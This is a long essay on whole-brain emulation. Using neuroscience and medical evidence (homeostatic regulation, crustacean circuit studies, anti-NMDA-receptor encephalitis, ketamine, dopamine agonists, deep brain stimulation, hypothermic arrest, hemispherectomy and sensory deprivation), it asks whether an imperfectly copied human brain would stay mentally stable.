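*Stability of Neuronal Networks with Homeostatic Regulation* (Harnack, Pelko et al., 2015) describes homeostatic regulation as a feedback loop, much like a thermostat. The calcium inside a neuron probably records how active it has been. If the neuron has been too active for too long, it raises its firing threshold or weakens its excitatory synapses, and if it has been too quiet, it does the opposite. Changes to the threshold typically take many hours to days.

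If this machinery worked properly in the teacher's emulation, it could correct many errors that nobody had found. A circuit with w at 0.969 would start out too active, but its neurons would then raise their thresholds until its average activity returned to normal. This is probably the best reason to expect a slightly inaccurate copy to stabilize on its own.

The repair might be incomplete, however. In the simple circuit above, a higher threshold lowers average activity without changing w, so the circuit would still multiply a sudden input by 32. Weakening the synapses would correct both problems. An emulation that could adjust only its thresholds might seem calm in a quiet room and overreact when a door slammed.

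An emulation without homeostatic regulation would keep its original errors, and learning could make them worse. In Hebbian plasticity, neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, which makes them more likely to fire together again. *Prolonged Activity Deprivation Causes Pre- and Postsynaptic Compensatory Plasticity*, a 2024 study of mouse cortex, states that without homeostatic regulation, this process would lead to runaway activity or too little activity. An emulation that could learn but not regulate itself might therefore be less stable than one that could do neither.

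Regulation can also do damage if it runs at the wrong speed. Harnack and colleagues simulated a network with w at 0.95 that was stable without regulation. When they added regulation with a time constant of half a second, the network began to oscillate and never stopped. In their single-neuron model, external input had almost no control over such oscillations. A lone neuron stayed stable with regulation about sixty times faster, so testing cells one at a time would not have revealed the danger. Another network could hold a signal for about a second, and its regulation needed a time constant of seven minutes to avoid oscillation altogether.

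Modellers can save computation by speeding up homeostatic regulation. *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* (Alonso, Rue and Marder, 2023) used a time constant of two seconds in a single model neuron, although a realistic one would be on the order of hours, so that long-term behaviour could be explored with a reasonable amount of computation. That is sensible for one neuron. A team waiting for a whole human emulation to settle would need far more computation, and so would have more reason to take the same shortcut, but it might destabilise the emulation's most strongly connected circuits.

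The strength of the correction also matters. Valakh, Wise and colleagues (2023), in *A transcriptional constraint mechanism limits the homeostatic response to activity deprivation*, studied slices of cortex from mice that lacked three proteins involved in controlling gene activity. At first the slices behaved like normal ones. The researchers then used a drug to silence both normal and altered slices for two days. When they removed the drug, bursts of activity were 3.6 times as frequent as before in the normal slices and nearly six times as frequent in the altered ones. Both returned to their usual level within another two days. The missing proteins normally restrain homeostatic regulation, and mice without them are prone to life-threatening seizures.

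An emulation with a similar fault could pass every test its builders gave it at rest. The fault might appear only after they switched off part of the simulated brain for two days to repair it. (Pausing the entire program would be safe, because regulation would stop too.) Age may offer some protection, and the teacher's brain was old when the laboratory scanned it. According to *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures*, another 2024 study, silencing the brain for 10 to 14 days early in life left animals with a lasting susceptibility to seizures, but silencing it later in development did not.

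### Many settings that work, and many more that don't

These calculations treat any departure from one correct set of parameter values as an error, but a circuit can work with many different sets, a property called parameter degeneracy. Marder's group has tested how much these sets can differ in the stomach circuits of lobsters and crabs.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified lobster circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations and compared the resulting rhythms with those of 99 real lobsters on 15 measures, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts. The rhythms of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the natural range on all 15 measures.

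These successful circuits had very little else in common. Across them, all but one of the synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum, and every combination of neurons worked with some set of synapses. Marder's laboratory has found that real animals also vary, with the conductances of the same identifiable neuron differing two- to sixfold from one crab to another.

This is good news for anyone who hopes to copy a brain from imperfect data, because if the teacher's circuits also have many workable settings, the laboratory doesn't need her exact values to get healthy activity. But almost 98 per cent of the combinations failed. Some circuits fell partly silent, others burst irregularly, and others fired in the wrong order. Prinz and colleagues concluded that a circuit needs a "well-balanced" set of values, so that an unusual value in one place makes up for an unusual value elsewhere.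 If a laboratory measured half of the teacher's values and took the rest from other people, the two halves might not balance, even if every value was normal in the person it came from.

One synapse, between two of the follower neurons, was an exception. It was almost always weak in the circuits that worked, exceeding 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1 per cent of them. So a circuit can tolerate large errors in most of its synapses but hardly any in one, and it may be impossible to tell from a synapse's appearance which kind it is.

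Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) tested this tolerance in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. They built 100 models that produced the same normal rhythm with different settings, then altered the settings at random by increasing amounts. Some models were more fragile than others, but all 100 tolerated errors in their synapses better than errors in their neurons' ion channels. This is a problem for the teacher's laboratory, because an electron microscope shows synapses far better than it shows ion channels. The result may not carry over to human cortex, where a neuron has thousands of inputs whose errors can partly cancel.

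Two circuits can also look alike under normal conditions and fail differently under stress. Marder's group has shown this by heating the neural circuits that control crabs' stomachs. At 11°C every animal's rhythm looks normal, and the pattern usually survives warming from 7 to 23°C, though it speeds up. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down in a different way in each animal. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the cells that set the pace and found that some sped up when heated, some slowed down and many stopped.

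The animals' histories left differences in their circuits that were not visible at 11°C, which Marder calls cryptic. By 31°C, circuits from crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, were still strongly active.

Changes in acidity give similar results. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis*, bathed 15 stomach circuits in increasingly acidic or alkaline salt water. The rhythm generally held from pH 6.1 to 8.8, a wider range than they expected given how sensitive ion channels are to acidity. At pH 5.5 and 10.4, some circuits kept going while others weakened or stopped. The circuit that drives the heart also responded differently from the one that drives the stomach.

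These experiments support both sides of the argument about emulation. The circuits withstand changes that affect every part of them at once, the kind of shared error that looks dangerous in theory. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness*, a 2023 study, even describes a circuit that recovered after a long period without its neuromodulators, chemicals it normally depends on. But evolution has had a very long time to produce settings that work across a range of temperatures. Marder notes that random searches for such settings in models rarely succeed, even when the models behave normally at the start.

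Builders of an emulation would also be searching for settings that work. In *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* (2022), researchers had to tune the background input to a simulated cortex before 48 of its 55 populations of cells fired at natural rates. Settings found this way may not work in other conditions, because a simulated brain's chemistry has to change when the person sleeps, panics or grieves. A copy of the teacher tuned during calm wakefulness might be fine until it first panicked or tried to sleep.

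### Seizure, disturbance or drift

No experiment has traced a copying error in an emulation to a psychological symptom, so the effects on a mind have to be inferred from how circuits behave. That behavior suggests three possibilities.

Gross failure is the easiest to recognise. Activity can spread out of control, as in a seizure, stop, or alternate between the two. In *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks* (2022), modellers stimulated a self-regulating network too strongly and for too long. It grew new connections so fast that its firing rates rose out of control. Regulation then cut the connections back sharply, activity fell to zero and the cycle began again. An emulation in this state would presumably have no coherent thoughts, and its builders would know within minutes that something was wrong.

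In a subtler disturbance, the circuit still works, but badly. *Multi-Scale Expressions of One Optimal State Regulated by Dopamine* (2019) describes a model of working memory in the prefrontal cortex. The model came closest to its best state when one type of dopamine receptor was moderately active, and moved away from it when the receptor was too active or not active enough. If the laboratory misjudged these receptors throughout the teacher's brain, she might wake up, recognise her family and play the piano, yet keep losing the thread of a conversation. Amplification of 32 instead of 20 in a circuit that handles threat might make ordinary noises frightening. These examples are guesses, but such disturbances are more worrying than a seizure in one respect, because an emulation could live with one for a long time before anybody identified the cause.

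Slow drift is even harder to catch, because the copy works correctly at first. Alonso and colleagues ran an older model of a self-regulating neuron from two sets of random starting values. Both runs reached the correct firing pattern within about five minutes, and one kept it. In the other, the conductances kept changing while the activity still looked right, and by minute 50 the neuron was firing continuously instead of in bursts. Some of its conductances had grown ten-million-fold. The sensors meant to detect such problems still read almost normal, because the wrong pattern let in about as much calcium as the right one.

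Those minutes are short only because the simulation used a time constant of two seconds. With a time constant of one hour, the neuron would have looked healthy after six days and failed after about two months. A laboratory could therefore declare the teacher's emulation well at the end of its first week and still see it fail weeks later.

Alonso and colleagues largely fixed the problem by limiting how far conductances could grow and switching regulation off once the neuron was near its target. In about 98 per cent of 180 runs, the new version settled within two hours. Engineers could build similar limits into an emulation, but they would first have to know the target for each kind of cell. A wrong target would keep the cell in the wrong state.

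Some faults would appear only under stress. Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, exposed 20 model neurons to three half-hour periods of high potassium, which normally stops them from bursting. Nineteen of them recovered faster in the later exposures than in the first, though their resting activity looked the same as before. The models regulate themselves by slowly changing the number of ion channels and by quickly changing the voltages at which the channels open. An example neuron with only the quick process couldn't recover during the exposure, and with only the slow process it recovered but fell silent once the potassium returned to normal. A copy that included only one of these processes could therefore run well until its first serious stress, then break down during it or just after.

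### Would even a perfect copy go its own way?

In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores (2011) argues that a copy would diverge from its original even if the scan were perfect, because neurons fire with some random variation. He cites evidence that this noise resembles what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and each event can have unpredictable later effects. Shores argues that two minds subject to such noise could "veer off wildly" from each other, and that copying a particular person might produce somebody else.

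Shores compares the brain to a slot machine. An exact physical duplicate would produce the same results as the original, so anyone could use it to predict the original's next result. A copy that preserved the machine's unpredictability would produce its own results. Shores suspects that a faithful emulation would have to be like the second kind of copy, and would therefore not continue the original person's life.

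Shores is right about divergence, and his point doesn't depend on wild randomness. Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of their simulated cortex of 31,346 neurons and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages of matching neurons were more than halfway to being as different as in unrelated runs. When the researchers removed the randomness and added one extra spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged. Shifting most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond also made them diverge. If real cortex behaves like this, no copy will reproduce its original's spikes exactly for even a second.

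But the same circuit responded reliably to input like the sensory signals that the thalamus sends to the cortex. Its cells fired at nearly the same times in each run, sometimes within a millisecond, even though their background activity had diverged completely. The simulation also gives little support to the claim that the fluctuations would be wild. In most of its neurons, the number of spikes varied less between runs than it would if each spike came at a random time. The runs lasted one second and covered only a small piece of cortex, so they can't rule out wilder swings in a whole brain over months. But fluctuations can't be limitless, because a neuron has a maximum firing rate.

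Whether the diverging copy is still the same person as the teacher is a separate question from whether she is mentally well. If the living teacher could have started the same morning twice, small differences in her neurons would have made the two mornings diverge too. She might have practised a different piece or lost her temper with a different pupil. An emulation that differs from her only in ways like these is doing what her own brain would have done.

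Chance can make a working copy behave differently from the original, so a difference alone doesn't show a malfunction. A copy has malfunctioned if it does something the original would hardly ever have done from the same starting point, such as becoming terrified of her own piano. Observing a single copy isn't always enough to tell, because an unlucky run of events could have left the original terrified too. If ten copies from the same scan all developed the same terror in different surroundings, chance would be a poor explanation, and the builders should look for an error that all ten share.

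## What does medicine show about how much disturbance a mind can withstand?

Crab circuits and computer models show how an error changes the way neurons fire, but not what the change would be like for a person. Doctors have better evidence on that because they have treated people who lost one kind of receptor, took drugs that imitate one transmitter, had half the brain removed, or had no blood flow to the brain for half an hour. Many of these patients could later describe what had happened to them.

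### Losing one kind of receptor

NMDA receptors are proteins on the surface of neurons. They respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and help form memories. In 2005, doctors described four young women who had become psychotic and had antibodies against a protein that turned out to be the NMDA receptor. The illness, anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis, affects one or two people per million each year, most of them young and female. The antibodies bind the receptors together, and the neurons then pull the receptors inside, where they no longer pick up signals.

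Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues (2025), in *Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis*, describe how the illness usually unfolds. It often begins with psychosis and strange behaviour alone. Many patients have delusions of grandeur or persecution, sleep very badly, and swing within minutes or hours between extreme agitation and catatonia, a state in which a person may stop moving or responding. Most develop seizures, abnormal movements or reduced consciousness within days or weeks, but in 5 to 10 per cent the symptoms remain mainly psychiatric throughout. Doctors at first mistake the illness for a primary psychiatric disorder in nearly half of patients.

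The brain's wiring may look almost normal in anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis. In cultured rat neurons, patients' antibodies did not change the number of synapses, dendritic branching, other glutamate receptors or cell survival, according to *In vivo effects of antibodies from patients with anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis*. About 60 per cent of patients have unremarkable brain scans. A laboratory could therefore copy a patient's connectome correctly at the height of the illness and find little in it to explain the psychosis.

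Patients' brains are also inflamed, so the missing receptors may not explain every symptom. Experiments on mice help separate these two possible causes. Mice whose brains were infused with patients' antibodies had memory problems, lost interest in pleasant things and became more prone to seizures. All of these effects reversed once the antibodies had cleared. This supports the receptor explanation, though it is hard to tell whether a mouse has psychosis.

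The loss of receptors is also large. The illness shows that losing most receptors of one type can severely disturb a mind even when nearly everything else is intact, but it doesn't show what a 2 per cent error would do.

### The same receptor, blocked for an hour

Ketamine, an anaesthetic, blocks NMDA receptors without inflaming the brain. At lower doses people stay awake and can describe what they are experiencing. *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms and Implications for Its Therapeutic Use* (Beck, Hindley and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 studies of 725 healthy volunteers, each of whom received both ketamine and a placebo.

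Ketamine temporarily raised scores for hallucinations, delusions and disorganised thinking by about 1.55 standard deviations, and scores for blunted emotion and withdrawal by 1.16. On one widely used scale, the total score rose by an average of 18.4 points, roughly the difference between mild and marked illness in a patient with schizophrenia.

These figures are probably near the top of the range. Beck and colleagues used results from the highest dose in each study, measured when symptoms peaked. They also found signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect on total symptoms from 1.50 to 1.37. Volunteers can often tell when they have had ketamine, even when researchers try to hide it, so some may have reported what they expected to feel.

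Even so, an effect this large in healthy people is hard to explain away. The ketamine volunteers had no brain inflammation, so these studies avoid the main weakness of the evidence from encephalitis. Their own main weakness is that the drug wears off, but encephalitis provides evidence about longer disturbances. A copy with the wrong receptor settings would have them for as long as it ran, or until somebody found the error.

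The dose, or perhaps the speed of delivery, also made a difference. Hallucinations and similar symptoms increased about twice as much in volunteers who received a rapid injection followed by a slow infusion as in those who received only the infusion. But only two studies used the infusion alone, and the rapid injection may have produced a higher peak concentration of the drug.

### Gamblers who had never gambled

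Drugs that doctors prescribe for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease can also change what a person wants. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow and difficult. Drugs called dopamine agonists imitate the missing dopamine at its receptors. Some of them, including pramipexole and ropinirole, act strongly on D3 receptors, which are relatively common in brain areas involved in reward. *The role of metacognitive beliefs in impulse control disorders and addictive-like behaviors*, a 2026 study, describes the likely result as an imbalance between reward and the restraint that the prefrontal cortex normally provides, although the exact mechanism is still uncertain.

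The best-known evidence comes from the DOMINION study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. MDedge reported the study's results from a medical congress where Daniel Weintraub and colleagues presented them.

| Current disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Problem gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
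| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of the four | 17% | 7% |

The researchers selected patients at random during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them, as NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains. That makes the sample better than the case reports doctors had relied on before. But the study looked at each patient only once, so it can't rule out that people who were already more impulsive were also more likely to be taking the drugs. (A manufacturer supported the study, though its results hardly favoured the industry.)

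Later work makes a causal link more likely. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found rates similar to those reported earlier among 470 patients in Luxembourg: 15.4 per cent of those taking an agonist had the disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Over two years of follow-up with 156 patients, the disorder became more common among those taking agonists. The study measured it with a single item on a rating scale, which is a rather crude test.

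Parkinson's disease damages the brain, which might itself make patients vulnerable to impulse-control disorders. Patients with pituitary tumours take some of the same kinds of drugs without having Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, published in August 2026, found that the odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.39 times as high among pituitary patients who took dopamine agonists as among people who did not. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour but not for gambling.

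Reducing the dose of a dopamine agonist usually helps. *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour* (Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors added another medicine so that patients could take less of the agonist. The compulsive behaviour disappeared in a third of the patients and lessened in half. In a second trial, patients switched from an agonist to levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, for 12 weeks. Their impulsivity fell on average, but several became more impulsive.

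A wrong dopamine setting in the teacher's emulation might have similar effects. She could remember her pupils, play as well as ever and pass any intelligence test, yet still spend every night gambling online. Her friends might think being uploaded had made her enjoy taking risks.

But the DOMINION figures are also evidence of resilience. Among the patients who took an agonist, 83 per cent had none of the four disorders, even though the drug acted on dopamine receptors throughout the brain. The drugs seem to account for roughly ten extra cases per hundred patients. If copies vary as patients do, a faulty setting of similar size might cause no obvious problem in most copies and a serious one in a few.

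### An electrode a few millimetres out of place

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes that deliver a continuous series of electrical pulses. To treat Parkinson's disease, the surgeon often places them in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. An electrode mainly changes activity near its tip, whereas the drugs described above act wherever their receptors are.

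Electrically stimulating a small part of the brain can be enough to alter a person's mood. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a 73-year-old man whose mood rose abnormally under stimulation. The change tracked activation of the lower, inner part of the left subthalamic nucleus. Because this is a single case, it doesn't show how often stimulation has this effect.

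Evidence on personality is weaker. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, researchers assessed 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients scored lower on persistence, and their relatives thought they had become more impulsive. The study had no untreated group for comparison. The patients were also taking less dopamine medication by then, and Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* emphasises.

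Families report changes that questionnaires might miss. One carer interviewed for *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* described a man who had started crying at emotional films, which he had never done before. Only a few participants described such changes. Some faded after a few months and others remained.

Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, describe the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of this research. The case of the 73-year-old supports the worry that a fault in the wrong few millimetres of an emulated brain could disturb mood while leaving the rest of the mind much as it was. The evidence does not justify concluding that a small local fault would change who the person is.

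### How well people recover from the encephalitis

Anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis is some of the best evidence that minds are fragile, but most patients get much better. *Treatment and prognostic factors for long-term outcome* (Titulaer, McCracken and colleagues, 2013) followed 501 patients, nearly all of whom received treatment to suppress the immune attack or remove a tumour that had set it off. About half of those treated improved within four weeks. Two years after the illness began, 81 per cent of the 252 patients still under observation could manage daily life independently. Thirty patients died during those two years.

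However, patients who regain their independence can still have cognitive impairments. *Long-Term Cognitive, Functional, and Patient-Reported Outcomes in Patients With Anti-NMDAR Encephalitis* (Brenner, Ruhe and colleagues, 2024) reports on Dutch patients who took detailed tests of memory, language, perception and attention. Their scores rose steeply in the first six months and more slowly until about three years after diagnosis. Of the 44 patients tested after that, 91 per cent were rated as having a good outcome on the usual disability scale, but 34 per cent had an impairment in at least one of the four areas and 30 per cent had not returned to work or school.

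Some healthy people would also score that low in one area out of four, so the illness can't explain all of the 34 per cent. But the patients in the study had been less ill than average. About a third had needed intensive care, compared with 58 per cent of the Dutch patients who did not take part. Long-term damage across all patients is therefore probably worse than these figures suggest.

Psychiatric problems can outlast the acute illness. In one study that Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues cite, 14 per cent of patients temporarily met the criteria for schizophrenia during recovery if assessors disregarded their recent neurological symptoms. *Psychiatric Symptoms of Patients With Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis* reports that 46 per cent of a Chinese cohort had recovered fully after a median of 17 months, but that aggression persisted in 23 of the 96 patients.

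A mind can evidently go through weeks of psychosis and recover, usually in recognisable form. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, most neurons survive, so they can restore their receptors once treatment removes the antibodies.

### Stopping the brain and starting it again

Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest is the closest medicine comes to stopping a human mind and restarting it. Surgeons use it when they must stop all blood flow to the brain to repair the body's main artery near the heart. They cool the patient first, often to about 20°C, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* puts the safe period at that temperature at 20 to 30 minutes.

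Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, studied 36 patients whose body temperature fell to an average of 19.7°C. They obtained usable recordings of brain activity from only nine. Eight of these were already flat in the five minutes before blood flow stopped, and all nine were flat in the five minutes after it resumed. Within about a week of surgery, most patients had passed a basic mental test and were giving interviews, and the researchers interviewed 35 of the 36 in all.

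The recordings weren't completely flat, though. Three patients showed slow delta waves, typical of deep sleep, while their circulation was stopped, but their recordings were flat just before and just after. Ross and colleagues regard the waves as possible signs of some level of consciousness. It would be odd for brain activity to appear only when the blood supply stops, and electrical interference seems at least as likely. Sensors on the forehead also can't show that the whole brain is inactive.

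Cooling a patient to 20°C does not reliably stop the brain's electrical activity. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, between 75 and 88 per cent of patients still have measurable activity at that temperature, and surgeons would have to cool them to about 12.7°C to stop it in more than 95 per cent. Many people who have had the operation therefore never had a fully silent brain, so the relevant evidence here comes from those who did.

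Ross and colleagues did not compare the patients' memories or personalities before and after surgery. Other researchers have tested verbal memory, but *Optimization of Hypothermic Protocols for Neurocognitive Preservation in Aortic Arch Surgery* (2024) says that their studies often draw on narrow groups of patients and rarely allow for differences in surgical technique. More general outcomes are encouraging. *Effect of moderate hypothermic circulatory arrest on neurological outcomes in elderly patients* cites a 2018 study that found similar long-term survival and quality of life in patients who had circulatory arrest and those who had heart bypass surgery without it.

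The operation carries risks. *Neuroprotection in aortic arch surgery*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that strokes were 1.74 times as common with deep cooling as with moderate cooling. Subtle memory loss may also go unnoticed. But if electrical silence in the brain erased patients' memories of their past, surgeons would almost certainly have noticed, because patients wake up and talk to their families.

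### What a restarted brain does and doesn't prove

Whatever holds a person's memories and character must therefore be able to survive a period without electrical activity. This counts against the idea that a mind exists only as an unbroken pattern of firing. It is also the best medical support for the idea that the music teacher could be copied from a preserved brain, which has no electrical activity.

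Normal brain activity returns when surgeons warm the patient, even though they don't record what each neuron was doing before the pause or restore those signals afterwards. This also suggests that the laboratory probably doesn't need to know which of the teacher's neurons were firing when she died, as long as the rest of the model is right.

But "the rest of the model" includes a lot. A cold brain still has its receptors in place, its proteins in their chemical states, its genes switched on or off, and its neuromodulators in or around the cells. Cooling slows this chemistry but doesn't erase it. The slow molecular traces that Byrnes describes, such as the ones that let an animal connect a taste with nausea hours later, could presumably survive half an hour in the cold along with the wiring.

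Circulatory arrest can't show whether wiring alone is enough to restore a mind, because it preserves the brain's chemistry as well. A chilled patient resumes with the same brain, while an emulation has to be built from scans of the original.

### Living with half a brain

Surgeons occasionally remove or disconnect one whole hemisphere of the brain to stop severe seizures. Many of the patients are children with Rasmussen's encephalitis, a rare disease that inflames one side of the brain. The result is usually not catastrophic, even though the patients lose the use of half of their cerebral cortex.

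Surgery to remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain usually leaves cognitive function stable. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* (2026) reviews a study of 44 patients in which 68 per cent were free of seizures at their last check and 64 per cent had stable cognitive function after surgery. In a smaller series, all six patients recovered a verbal IQ above 70. The review calls that normal, though 70 is well below the average of 100. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper about people who lack one hemisphere from before birth, cites a study of 71 children, on average seven years old at surgery, whose cognitive performance changed little after the operation.

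The seizures had often impaired these children already, so a child who remained stable after surgery was not necessarily unharmed. The damaged hemisphere may also have been contributing little by the time the surgeon removed it, and the healthy side may have taken over some of its work. Sudden loss of the same tissue in a healthy adult would be a much harsher test.

There are adult cases, however. For *Case Report* (2022), Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after he lost the use of almost an entire hemisphere to a massive stroke. In his remaining hemisphere, all seven brain networks they examined were more strongly connected to one another than in 20 healthy people. Researchers have seen similar changes in other patients, but *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* notes that the process behind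 such recoveries is still hard to identify. Nor can one man who did well show how adults usually fare.

These operations succeed because a hemisphere that keeps triggering seizures can do more harm than a missing one. This suggests that an emulation may be worse off with a region running on bad data than with that region missing. If part of the teacher's scan were badly damaged, her laboratory might do better to leave that part out than to fill it with guesses. But that would be better only if the rest of the emulation could reorganise itself, which a model with fixed synapses could not do.

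Cochlear implants depend on the same ability to reorganise, since the brain has to learn what their crude signals mean. An emulation with crude simulated ears might therefore adapt to them, but one with errors in its auditory cortex would have to adapt using the circuits that contained the errors.

### How far the comparison with patients holds

Almost all these patients once had a working brain. An illness, a drug or a surgeon then changed one part of it, leaving the other parts suited to one another. An early emulation might never have worked. From the start, its NMDA receptors could be too weak, its dopamine receptors too sensitive and many of its ion channels based on other people's. Prinz and colleagues' simulated lobster circuits, only 2.2 per cent of which produced a natural rhythm, may be a better guide to that situation than any patient.

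Several faults at once would also be harder to treat. Cabrera-Maqueda and colleagues note that drugs that block dopamine D2 receptors relieve hallucinations in schizophrenia but make patients worse if their hallucinations come from Parkinson's disease or dementia. Those patients respond better to a drug that blocks a serotonin receptor. An engineer therefore couldn't tell from hallucinations alone which setting to change, and if the teacher's emulation had both kinds of fault, correcting one could make the other worse.

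Living patients also have the advantage of neurons that adjust themselves through homeostatic regulation, and every recovery described above relies on some form of self-repair. After encephalitis, the neurons still make NMDA receptors and return them to their synapses. An emulated neuron would do this only if the emulation's builders had included the process and given it the right target.

Self-repair can also spread a fault from one chemical system to another. In mice, the antibodies against NMDA receptors reduced one type of dopamine receptor and increased another. An emulation without such adjustments might at least avoid spreading its faults this way.

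Emulated neurons also don't die from seizures or lack of oxygen unless somebody programs them to. Brenner and colleagues link the lasting memory problems after encephalitis to structural damage in the hippocampus, which other researchers have seen on brain scans. A faulty emulation need not suffer that kind of damage, and the scan it was made from would still be on file with every neuron in place.

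The greatest advantage is that engineers could change a setting throughout the brain in an instant and undo it just as quickly. A doctor who suspects that a dopamine agonist is causing a patient's gambling has to reduce the dose and wait. The teacher's engineers could save her state, lower the sensitivity of her dopamine receptors, see how she behaved, and restore the saved state if she got worse. They could also run several copies of her to compare different settings. This could make some faults much easier to treat in an emulation than in a person.

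How much it would help depends on how quickly the effects appear. Ketamine works within minutes, so a similar fault in an emulation should respond quickly to the right correction. In the Luxembourg study, impulse-control problems kept becoming more common over two years. An engineer might try a setting for a simulated day, see nothing wrong and leave it in place. Running the emulation faster than real time would shorten the wait, if the laboratory had enough computing power.

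Correcting the setting might not cure the mind at once. Patients with encephalitis keep improving for up to three years, perhaps partly because antibodies can persist at low levels for months or years and partly because the brain needs time to relearn what it lost. Learning could also preserve the effects of a fault after it is corrected. If the teacher's emulation had gambled compulsively for a year, correcting her dopamine settings might remove the urge that started the gambling, but not necessarily the habit. Restoring a copy saved before that year would remove the habit, but also everything else she had learned since.

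## Could an accurate copy break down because of how it has to live?

Even if the laboratory copies the music teacher's brain accurately, with all her receptors and synapses at the correct settings and neurons that regulate themselves as hers did, the emulation might still break down. Healthy people sometimes break down when their circumstances are bad enough, and no human has ever lived in circumstances as strange as an emulation's.

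Bostrom has remarked that an emulation might behave abnormally in an unfamiliar digital environment. Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, goes much further in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, concluding that emulations "will almost certainly go insane". He argues that human minds evolved for a prehistoric way of life and already cope badly with the modern one, and says that 15 per cent of people in developed countries are severely depressed. In his view, moving into a computer would be a far bigger change than the move to modern life. Engineers could simulate sunlight, exercise and a prehistoric diet, but for every factor they controlled there might be thousands they had never considered.

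His own figure counts against his certainty, because it implies that 85 per cent of people have moved from the savannah to the office without becoming severely depressed. Listing many changes also does little to show how much each one matters. Four seem especially likely to matter: a crude body, isolation, an altered speed of life, and the knowledge of being a copy that other people can pause, duplicate or delete. Researchers have studied people who lost most of their senses, movement or company. Nobody has lived at a different speed or as a copy, so claims about those two changes have to rest on arithmetic and guesswork.

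### A body that doesn't feel like one

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an emulation would always need a robotic or simulated body. Much of the brain, including frontal areas involved in planning, contains maps of the body and the senses, and nobody can clearly separate the areas that sense from the areas that think. Linssen and Lemmens conclude that thinking can't exist without the brain structures that deal with the body and the world.

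That is a good reason not to leave out the teacher's motor cortex in the hope of keeping only her judgement. But it doesn't show what would happen if her motor cortex were present and had very little to do.

Linssen and Lemmens also consider bodies that work badly. People in virtual reality lose the sense of being there if the virtual body lags behind their movements, or if they see an object in one place and feel it in another. They speculate that the teacher might feel a kind of claustrophobia if she found her new body hard to use. But they also cite evidence that people adapt quickly. Someone who steers a robot while looking through its camera soon feels located where the robot is. If an experimenter then holds the robot over a cliff, the person's skin responds as it would to a threat to their own body. However, these volunteers could stop at any time and return to a body that worked.

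If the teacher's senses failed altogether, the first effects might come well before the twelve hours that Moravec mentions. In *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014) put 36 volunteers in a dark, silent chamber for 25 minutes each. Half had scored high on a questionnaire about proneness to hallucinations and half low. Each volunteer also spent 25 minutes alone in an ordinary office. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire on psychosis-like experiences, with a maximum score of 144.

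The hallucination-prone group averaged 37 after the office and 49 after the chamber, and the other group averaged 20 and 27. Perceptual distortions roughly doubled in both groups, but paranoia hardly changed and nobody asked to leave early.

Daniel and Mason (2015), in *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation*, tested 46 people and found that proneness to hallucinations best predicted how strongly someone reacted to sensory deprivation. Anxiety at the time also helped predict the reaction, but suggestibility did not, though researchers in the 1960s had come to suspect that it explained how such volunteers reacted.

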